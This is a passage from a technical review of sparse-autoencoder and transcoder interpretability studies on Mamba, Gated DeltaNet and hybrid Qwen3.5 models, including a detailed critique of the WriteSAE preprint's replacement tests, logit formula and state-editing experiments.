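Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a stronger claim about similarity. They compared Mamba-130M with the smaller Pythia-70M, using the residual stream at one layer about halfway through each model (layer 12 of 24 and layer 3 of 6, counting from zero). Their Mamba SAE had 12,288 atoms, and an existing SAE for Pythia had 32,768. Over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they recorded whether each atom was active, and then matched each Mamba atom to the Pythia atom with the highest Jaccard similarity:

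J = (tokens where both atoms are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

They counted a Mamba atom as aligned if its best match had J above 0.35. This was true of 12,285 atoms, or 99.98%.

However, the best matches had similarities of only 0.234 to 0.412. If two atoms are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means that they coincide on 52% of each atom's active tokens. Even the best pair would coincide on only 58%. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the range of scores, and a threshold of 0.42 would have left no atoms classified as aligned. They acknowledge that their categories only describe their data.

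They also acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Suppose two unrelated atoms are each active on a share p of tokens, independently of each other. Their expected similarity is then about

J = p / (2 − p)

This is 0.005 if p is 1%, and 0.38 if p is 55%. A score of 0.35 would be far above chance for sparse atoms but no better than chance for atoms active on more than half of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their atoms are active.

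The narrow range of scores is another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues found many almost perfect matches, mostly between atoms for single tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues' models also share a tokenizer, so we would expect at least a few pairs with a similarity close to 1. Their method may have lowered the scores by counting very weak activity as fully active, or at least one of the SAEs may not have learned clean features.

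The unequal dictionary sizes are another problem, because a larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba atom more chances of a good match. The search also ran only from Mamba to Pythia. If a fixed-size state forces Mamba to give up some features, those features should be in Pythia but not in Mamba. This search can't find them because each of the 12,288 Mamba atoms has only one best match, which leaves at least 20,480 Pythia atoms unmatched. Wang and colleagues' study, which has baselines and searches in both directions, is much better evidence that the two architectures learn similar features.

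### The "junk drawer" atom

Nagaraj and colleagues then examined one of the three atoms that fell below their threshold. Mamba's atom 4454, which they call a "junk drawer", responded strongly to times in tables, a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside a Spanish phrase. The strongest examples for its closest match in Pythia were all line breaks after the time "5:00" in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba packs unrelated formatting details into one feature to save space in its state, but present this as a hypothesis based on a single example.

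A polysemantic atom can also result from an SAE with too few atoms. Suppose a model represents slashes, hyphens and odd capitals with three vectors of length 1. Half of each vector's squared length lies along a shared direction for unusual formatting, and the other half lies along a direction of its own. All four directions are at right angles, so the model has no superposition here. If the SAE has only one atom left for all three features, it can use that atom in different ways:

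| Direction of the atom | Slashes | Hyphens | Capitals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector for slashes | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The sum of the three vectors | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages show how much of each vector's squared length the atom can reconstruct. If the three features are equally common and the sparsity penalty is small, training favours the sum, which produces a polysemantic atom even though the model keeps the features separate. This is plausible for Mamba because its dictionary had 16 atoms per dimension of the residual stream, compared with 64 for Pythia. Nagaraj and colleagues also mention this explanation but argue that the atom's focus on formatting makes it less likely. However, a small dictionary produces that kind of focus in the example above.

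The strongest examples may also be unrepresentative. The two atoms had a similarity of 0.324, so at least 32% of the tokens that activate the Mamba atom must also activate its match in Pythia. Either line breaks after "5:00" make up about a third of the mixed set of tokens that activate the Mamba atom, or the Pythia atom is less specific than its strongest examples suggest.

Polysemantic atoms also occur in transformers, which have no recurrent state. When Wang and colleagues inspected Pythia atoms whose best match in Mamba had a correlation below 0.2, most showed no clear pattern in the text they responded to. Researchers could test the capacity explanation by training SAEs of several sizes on both models. If larger dictionaries separate slashes from hyphens, the mixing came from the SAE. If they never do, Mamba itself may mix these features, but possibly in the residual stream rather than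 the recurrent state.

Nagaraj and colleagues also found atoms for document landmarks, such as the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and suggest that these help Mamba reset its state. They did not measure the state's decay at these tokens, which would test this directly.

### Transcoders for Mamba

An SAE reconstructs an activation but doesn't show how a layer computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to predict the output of a transformer's feedforward layer from its input. In transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs.

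The Mamba version seems to exist only as a blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*. Its author trained a four-layer Mamba on simple children's stories, and then a transcoder for each layer to predict the layer's entire output from the residual stream before it. After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", the model's top prediction was "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 was strongly active. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so" alone changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". The author traced the feature's activity back through one channel of layer 0 to the word "eat".

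A basic limitation of this method is that the transcoder doesn't receive the Mamba layer's state, which helps determine the layer's output. A transformer's feedforward layer doesn't pose this problem because its output at each token depends only on its input there. The residual stream entering layer 0 of Mamba contains only the token's embedding. The transcoder there must therefore give the same output for "so" in every text, even if the real layer has just retrieved information about food from its state. A transcoder in a later layer can detect such information only after an earlier layer has read it from its state and added it to the residual stream.

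To follow information through the state, the post therefore uses the model's own weights. In one channel, the effect of a write at token s on the read at token t depends on

Cₜ · (aₛ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ aₜ ⊙ Bₛ)

which is the overlap between the query and the key after decay. The post treats the convolution as if it only rescaled each token's activations. But Wang and colleagues' patching results show that in Mamba-130M the convolution carries information from one token to the next. If the small model behaves similarly, this method could attribute information about "eat" to the following word.

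These weights could still help measure interference because, for a chosen target token, they show how much every other token contributes to the same read. The post uses them only to trace the main path to one feature.

### Hybrid models

Researchers have also trained SAEs on models that combine recurrent and attention layers. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released SAEs for several language models, including four versions of Qwen3.5 with 2 to 35 billion parameters. They trained a separate SAE on the residual stream of every layer. Each SAE has a dictionary of about 32,000 to 128,000 atoms and allows 50 or 100 of them to be active at each token.

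*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and the rest use full attention. Removing the recurrent layers raised perplexity by a factor of more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers raised it by a factor of about 82. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many recurrent layers, but the residual stream clearly depends on what they compute.

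Still, the SAEs can't separate the contributions of the two kinds of layer, because after the first attention layer an atom may reflect information from a recurrent state, the key-value cache, or both. The two steering examples in *Qwen-Scope*, which suppress unwanted Chinese text and produce a classical Chinese style, use the earlier Qwen3 models rather than Qwen3.5.

### From the residual stream to the state

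Residual-stream features can show that information passed through a recurrent state. In a pure Mamba model, tokens exchange information only through the convolutions and the states. Each convolution reaches back three tokens, so 12 layers reach back at most 36. If a feature after layer 12 depends on a word 100 tokens earlier, at least one state must have carried that information. This argument doesn't work for a hybrid model, where attention could have retrieved the word directly.

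Inferring how the state stores the information is much harder. Suppose a state stores v₁ under the key (1, 0) and v₂ under (0, 1). The keys don't overlap, but a read with the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂, so the residual stream receives a mixture. If the second key is instead (0.5, 0.87), the keys do overlap, but the query (0.87, −0.5) returns only 0.87v₁. Whether the residual stream receives a mixture therefore doesn't determine whether the keys overlap.

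Counting atoms doesn't settle the question either. If all 24,576 atoms from one of Wang and colleagues' SAEs were real features, the residual stream would have to hold them in superposition, but a single layer's state has enough dimensions in principle to give each one its own orthogonal direction.

Researchers could connect the autoencoder's atoms to the recurrent state by adding one atom's direction to a layer's input and recording how the layer's state changes. They could then repeat this with a second atom, and the cosine similarity between the two changes would measure how much the features overlap in the state. They would have to compare the states a few tokens after the addition, because the convolution delays writes. They would also need many different texts, because the key and strength of each write depend on the context. None of these studies has tried this.

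## Sparse autoencoders for the writes of Gated DeltaNet

WriteSAE (Young, single-author preprint, May 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on a recurrent state instead of the residual stream. Most of the experiments use the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid language model. Each of these layers has 16 heads, and each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix.

### Why the atoms are matrices

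An atom from a residual-stream SAE is a single vector with no division into key and value, so it can't take the place of a write vkᵀ. A flat SAE, which treats the state as one long list of 16,384 numbers, does produce atoms of the right size. Young argues that these can't replace a write either, because the model reads the state by multiplying it with a query. That is too strong, since a query can multiply any 128 by 128 matrix. The real difference is that a flat atom usually corresponds to several writes at once. In two dimensions, for example, the identity matrix is the sum of two writes:

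I = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

A single write has rank 1, so reading it with any query returns a multiple of the same value. A flat atom in this model can combine up to 128 such writes.

WriteSAE therefore restricts each atom to an outer product uᵢwᵢᵀ, in which uᵢ plays the role of the value and wᵢ that of the key. This takes 256 numbers per atom instead of 16,384. Young ran 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and saved the state after every token, which gave about 5 million states per head. Each head gets its own SAE with 2,048 atoms. The SAE subtracts the average state M, computes an activity for each atom, keeps the 32 largest, and reconstructs the state as

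S ≈ M + Σ aᵢ uᵢwᵢᵀ

Training minimises the squared error, and an extra term revives atoms that have become inactive.

The restriction to rank 1 reduces accuracy only slightly in the early layers. The error was 8% higher than a flat SAE's in layer 1 and 4% higher in layer 9, but 75% higher in layer 17. One direction dominates the states less in layer 17, where the largest singular value is about three times the second, compared with twelve times in layer 1.

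The main experiments use head 4 of layer 9. Only 316 of the autoencoder's 2,048 atoms were ever active on the validation texts. Young divides these into 222 "registers", which partly align with the model's own writes (average cosine similarity 0.26), and 94 "bundles", which hardly do (0.01). Some registers respond to recognisable kinds of text. Atom F1335 is active at delimiters next to numbers in lists, and F53 on parts of names that the text has just introduced.

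### The replacement test

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model could use an atom in place of its own write, so Young tested this directly:

1. Run the model up to some token, encode the state after that token's write, and choose the atom with the largest activity.
2. Remove the token's write βvkᵀ from the state and add the atom, rescaled to the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries).
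3. Let the model continue, and compare its next-token probabilities with those from an unmodified run.
4. Repeat this with the write deleted and not replaced, and again with a random outer product of the same norm.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave a token a probability of 67% and the edited model gave it 100%, the divergence would be 0.40 nats. It would be about 1.1 nats if the original probability were 34%, and about 2.0 nats if it were 13%.

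| Layer (head 4) | Positions | Atom | Deletion | Random write | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The three middle columns show median divergences. The atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The layer 9 result rests on only eight atoms that Young had selected, but selection doesn't seem to explain it. In a test of 87 atoms from the same head, the average rate was 89.8%, with individual atoms between 61% and 100%. The average across the 15 testable heads in layer 9 was 89.3%.

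The atom is still an imperfect substitute. For a typical register, replacing the write with the atom changed the model's most likely next token 42% of the time, compared with 70% for deletion. The atom's advantage over deletion is also smaller in layers 1 and 17, where the ratio between the two is only about 1 to 1.4, although Young writes that a ratio of roughly 1 to 2.7 holds in all three layers.

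Deletion is also a harsher comparison than it sounds. Under the gated delta rule, a token erases what the state held under its key and stores the new value. Young's deletion removes only the stored part, βvkᵀ, and leaves the erasure in place. If a token repeats a pair that the state already holds, with β = 1 and no decay, skipping the whole update would do no harm, but deleting only βvkᵀ would make the state return nothing for that key. A test that skipped the whole update would show more clearly whether the atom is better than no write at all.

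The absolute divergences are also surprisingly large for one write in one head. In another test, Young deleted the write at every position where a register was active, across 20 passages. The loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token, compared with 0.226 for random writes of the same norm. The preprint gives median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual registers, roughly a thousandth of the pooled value of 0.40, and Young doesn't explain the difference. The ranking of atom, deletion and random write is therefore better supported than the size of the effects.

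### Atoms that win without resembling the write

Measured by distance, replacing a write with the atom should usually change it more than deleting it would, so the geometry doesn't support the explanation that the atom approximates the write. If the write and the atom both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), while the distance from the write to an empty write is 1. The atom is therefore closer to the write than an empty write is only if c is above 0.5. The registers' average is 0.26, which gives a distance of 1.22.

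Similarity to the write also hardly predicts which atoms succeed. In the broader test at layer 9, the results were as follows:

| Median cosine to the native write | Atoms | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 26 | 91.5% |
| 0 to 0.05 | 68 | 88.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 10 | 81.1% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 33 | 92.9% |
| 0.30 or more | 18 | 92.7% |

An atom with a cosine of zero or less is at least as far from the write as a typical random outer product. Yet these atoms usually do better than deletion and random writes usually do worse, so something other than closeness to the write must explain the atoms' success.

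The way Young selects the atom suggests one explanation. The SAE encodes the whole state rather than the latest write, so the most active atom represents whatever is most prominent in the state, which may come from much earlier tokens. Adding more of something the head already returns may disturb its output less than adding something unrelated or omitting the write.

Young's strongest baseline fits this explanation. It reconstructs the state with a flat SAE, then takes the leading component of the reconstruction's singular value decomposition (SVD). This component is always an outer product. Rescaled to the norm of the native write, it beat deletion at 91.36% of 1,851 positions in layer 9, compared with 91.25% for the WriteSAE atom at the same positions. Young interprets this to mean that decay leaves the state dominated by a single direction, which both methods find.

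Young does not report a simpler control, which would use the leading component of the actual state with no SAE. If this control also won about 91% of the time, the replacement test would provide little evidence about whether the dictionary had learned meaningful features.

In the replacement test, the bundle F87 beat deletion at 94% of 300 positions, but when Young amplified it to the native write's norm, its divergence was 13 times that of deletion. Young attributes the contrast to F87's low natural activity, but the replacement test as described also rescales every atom to the native norm, so the two results should have come from the same intervention.

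### From a change in the state to a change in the output

Young also derives a formula for how an edit to the state should change the model's logits. Suppose the edit adds εuwᵀ to the state at some token. The layer computes its later keys, values and gates from its input, which its own state can't affect as long as the text stays the same. The edited and unedited states therefore receive identical writes, which cancel when one subtracts one state from the other. The difference D evolves as

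Dₜ = αₜDₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

This multiplication acts only on the key side, so D always keeps the value direction u. If w is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, the correction in brackets has almost no effect, and each token just shrinks D by its decay:

D ≈ εG uwᵀ

where G is the product of the decays since the edit. A read with the query q then changes the head's output by εG(w·q)u. To get from there to the logit of a token, Young takes the dot product with g, the token's output embedding, which the model compares with its final activation to score that token:

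change in logit ≈ ε · G · (w·q) · (u·g)

For example, a decay of 0.98 at each of 20 tokens gives G = 0.67. With ε = 1, w·q = 0.5 and u·g = 2, the logit rises by 0.67.

The last step skips the layer's output projection and all later layers. Without the projection, u·g is undefined, because u has 128 entries and g has as many as the residual stream. In later experiments, Young includes the projection when choosing edits.

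The assumption about later keys is also questionable. Suppose w has a dot product of 0.2 with each of the next 20 keys, which are otherwise unrelated, and β is 1. Each correction then removes about 4% of what remains along w, leaving about 44% after 20 tokens, not counting decay. Atoms that represent a recurring kind of write should be especially affected, because the delta rule overwrites the old value whenever a similar key returns.

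Despite these simplifications, Young reports that the formula explains a median of 98% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.98) across seven registers and the bundle F87. An appendix gives nearly the same value for 50 atoms at four edit strengths. In the main text, Young describes the formula's predictions as having no fitted parameters.

The appendix contradicts that description. Young fits G there by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and output token. Each measured effect therefore has its own adjustable number, which can absorb the influence of the skipped layers and any overlap with later keys. If the values of G are shared across edit strengths, the high R² mainly shows that doubling an edit roughly doubles its effect.

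A fitted G could hide a mistake in the derivation. Young's recurrence places the key on the left of each outer product, but the formula compares the query with the vector on the right. Keys and values both have 128 dimensions in this model, so code that swaps them would still run.

The formula did much worse in a test that used new directions at a single position and apparently did not fit G to the results. Over 2,000 trials, it got the sign of the logit change right 84.6% of the time. But the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16, and R² was −0.06, slightly worse than always predicting the average change. Even with the best possible rescaling, the predictions would explain less than 3% of the variance. So in this one layer, the formula predicts the sign of an effect reasonably well, but not its size. R² was also slightly negative on Mamba-2 (−0.07) and a larger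 Qwen3.5 model (−0.05).

### Edits that change the text

Young tried several edits that visibly affected the output. The first concerned atom F412. Deleting the model's write at 150 positions where F412 was active lowered the log-probability of the atom's "preferred" token, "space", by a median of 0.116 nats. Young had identified this token by searching the vocabulary for the one that lost the most log-probability under the same deletion, so a drop was almost guaranteed unless the search used separate positions. The token was also an implausible continuation before the deletion, with a median rank of about 68,000 in a vocabulary of roughly 152,000. Adding the atom at 150 other positions had no significant effect, even at four times its natural strength.

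To make the model produce a chosen word, Young computes a value direction from the layer's output projection and the word's output embedding, then writes it into the state at three consecutive positions, each time with three times the norm of a native write. For words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of 20-token continuations containing the word from 33.3% to 100%. The share stayed at zero in three other groups, whose words ranked far lower or didn't fit the context.

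This is decent evidence that a few writes can promote a plausible word, but the effective sample may be much smaller than 300 trials. The experiment combined 30 prompts, five positions and eight target words in four groups, so each group probably had only two words. The rate for the successful group was 33.3% without an edit, 66.7% at half strength and 100% at full strength. These exact thirds suggest that large blocks of trials had the same outcome. The direction of the edit comes from the model's weights, not the dictionary, so the result provides no evidence that the learned atoms are features.

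A third edit does use atoms, from a dictionary that Young trained on the 0.8-billion-parameter model and applied, without retraining, to layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B. Amplifying the ten atoms per head that were most active at sentence boundaries reduced the number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying random atoms raised it to 19.0, but Young tested them only at twice that dose. Separately trained models generally use unrelated coordinates, so there's no reason to expect an atom to keep its meaning. The selected atoms may be arbitrary directions in the larger model's state that happen to correlate with sentence boundaries. Repeating the procedure with proper nouns in another layer of the larger model had no effect.

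Young calls the word edit the "first behavioral install at the matrix-recurrent write site". This seems to conflict with the state steering of Paulo and colleagues, who had already added a difference of average states to RWKV-v5's matrix state to make the model write in French and to turn a story about dogs into one about a sullen, unwelcoming pack. Young lists their study among those that read the residual stream and doesn't discuss the state steering. Young's edit also adds a matrix to the state, and differs mainly in that the matrix is a single outer product calculated to promote one word. Young's claim to have trained the first SAE with atoms shaped like a state's writes is more plausible.

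More recent work steers the state without a learned dictionary. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured how small changes in the recurrent state affect the final layer's activations, both directly and through later states, and averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. The average gives a direction in the state for every word in the vocabulary and accounts for the later layers, which Young's formula leaves to G. They then looked for concepts that a model needs for an answer but doesn't output. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they recovered these concepts better from the state than from the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, for example, the recovery score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the state and 0.460 for the residual stream.

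Editing only the state could also make the models name a different concept. But in two-step questions, the models often output the new concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it. A changed next word is therefore only weak evidence that an edit has replaced a stored feature that the model later uses.

### Other models

Young repeated the replacement test on several other models, and in three of them the atom did no better than deletion. The last column of the table gives results for the flat SAE followed by SVD on the models where Young tested it.

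| Model | WriteSAE atom beats deletion | Flat SAE and SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 91.25% | 91.36% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 82.85% | 76.30% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 48% | not tested |

The Mamba-2 result is the best evidence that the rank-1 restriction helps. In a later test with 100 atoms and 2,500 positions, the success rate rose to 88.1%. The median divergence was 0.97 with the learned atom, compared with 1.62 after deleting the write and 2.32 after substituting a random atom. Again, an atom's success was unrelated to its cosine with the native write. The word edit failed on Mamba-2, producing no increase in 3,600 trials.

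Young attributes differences between the models to the rank of their writes, and describes Mamba-2 and gated linear attention as updating a diagonal state. This seems to confuse the write with the decay, which can be written as a diagonal matrix. In the standard equations given earlier, both models add an outer product vkᵀ, just as Gated DeltaNet does. *ReplaySSM* (2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, writes the Mamba-2 update in the same way. Young's appendix describes the Mamba-2 state as a 128 by 64 matrix and lists a rank-1 decoder for it, so the atoms in this test were probably outer products too.

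The same method therefore also works on a second architecture, Mamba-2, but the proposed link between write rank and alignment no longer has support. Both models write with rank 1, yet registers have a median cosine of 0.262 in Gated DeltaNet and 0.0575 in Mamba-2. The models differ in size, training and update rule, and the Mamba-2 SAE kept 64 active atoms instead of 32, so there are many other possible explanations for the difference in alignment.

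DeltaNet shows even more clearly that alignment does not reliably predict success. Its six registers had a median cosine of 0.997 with the native write, the highest Young measured in any model, yet the atom beat deletion less than half the time. Young argues that, without decay, the state reflects the sum of all earlier writes, and the atom matches their average direction instead of the current write. This is plausible, since a single direction accounted for almost 98% of the state's squared norm.

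Decay alone doesn't make replacement work, though, since Qwen3.5-4B also has decay and substituting its atoms worked no better than deletion over 600 positions. Young writes in an appendix that the success rate stays above 89% across all Qwen3.5 sizes, which contradicts the 48% for Qwen3.5-4B. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the preprint gives cosines but no replacement test.

Young rules out insufficient training as the cause because the larger model's SAE had a lower reconstruction error. But raw errors aren't comparable between models whose states vary by different amounts, so insufficient training could still be the cause. The more general explanation is still sensible: training an SAE to reconstruct whole states doesn't specifically reward finding directions that resemble individual writes. Young suggests a training objective that does.

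### Different atoms from each training run

Young trained SAEs with three random seeds on the same states. The numbers of registers and bundles varied by only 4% to 12% across seeds, but fewer than 1% of atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. F53 and F1335, which come from a single dictionary, may therefore not appear in one trained with a different seed.

This threshold is somewhat stricter for matrices than for vectors. The cosine between two rank-1 atoms of length 1 is the product of two cosines:

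(u₁·u₂)(w₁·w₂)

If two atoms have a similarity of 0.94 in both their value directions and their key directions, the product is only 0.88, and they count as different. A rate below 1% is still very low.

Part of the problem may be that most matrices can be split into outer products in many ways. The identity matrix from the beginning is also the sum of two outer products along the diagonals:

I = ½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

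Both sums are exact and use two atoms each, but the atoms in one have a cosine of only 0.5 with those in the other. A single state isn't enough to determine which pairs the model stored. An SAE can identify them only if the same pairs recur in different combinations across many states. In this dictionary, 85% of the atoms are inactive, so it may not have been able to learn them.

Agreement on the number of registers is weak evidence for stable features. It could reflect the overall geometry of the states, such as how strongly they share one direction, even if the SAEs from different runs divide that geometry differently. Young also found both classes with another type of SAE, but that SAE kept about 1,142 of its 2,048 atoms active at a time, so it was hardly sparse. Comparing when atoms are active, as Wang and colleagues did for Mamba and Pythia, would show whether SAEs from different runs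 learn the same features with slightly different directions.

### Superposition as a starting assumption

Young notes that 1,024 tokens write to the same state and, citing superposition theory, predicts that the features they carry will overlap. Some of these writes must overlap, because at most 128 keys can be mutually orthogonal. But this overlap does not show that the features are in superposition, which would require more distinct features than dimensions.

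The dictionary is too small to test this. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard SAE has many more atoms than its input has dimensions. WriteSAE has 2,048 atoms for 16,384 dimensions, and only 316 atoms are active in the main experiment, few enough that they could all be orthogonal as matrices.

The features might still be crowded, for two reasons. First, the preprint gives an effective rank of about 70 for the variation in the states, so most of that variation may take place in far fewer than 16,384 dimensions. Second, the 316 atoms have 316 key directions in a 128-dimensional space, so some of these must overlap, and by the lower bound given at the beginning, at least one pair must have a dot product of 0.07 or more. Both arguments hold only if the atoms are real, separate features, and their instability across seeds gives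 reason to doubt this.

The overlap between key directions, w₁·w₂, is a more informative measure of interference than orthogonality between atoms, but Young doesn't report it. The cosine between two atoms is the product of the cosine between their keys and the cosine between their values, so the atoms are orthogonal as matrices if either cosine is zero. If the atoms have the same key and orthogonal values, every query returns both values in equal proportion, and no query can retrieve one without the other. If the keys are orthogonal and the values identical, a suitable query can retrieve either atom alone.

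Even a stable dictionary of outer products might not contain the model's features. Suppose a token's value is the sum of two features, v₁ + v₂, and its key is the sum of two others, k₁ + k₂. The write is then

(v₁ + v₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₁k₂ᵀ + v₂k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

This write has rank 1 but contains four combinations of a value feature and a key feature. The SAE can use one atom for the whole write or four atoms, one for each combination. With 100 value features and 100 key features, there would be 10,000 possible combinations, about five times the number of atoms in the dictionary. A dictionary that listed value and key features separately would need only 200 entries.

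The directions that Wang and Reid calculate don't resolve the question either. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has dimensions (2,560 in this Mamba-2 model), so the directions for different words must overlap. But Wang and Reid get these directions by translating the state into residual-stream coordinates, so the directions would overlap even if the state stored every word separately.

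Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of WriteSAE, but Young has released the code, the trained dictionaries and the saved states. With these, researchers could add one atom to a state and measure how the readings of the other atoms change. If atoms interfere as stored pairs do, the changes should grow with the overlap between the atoms' keys.
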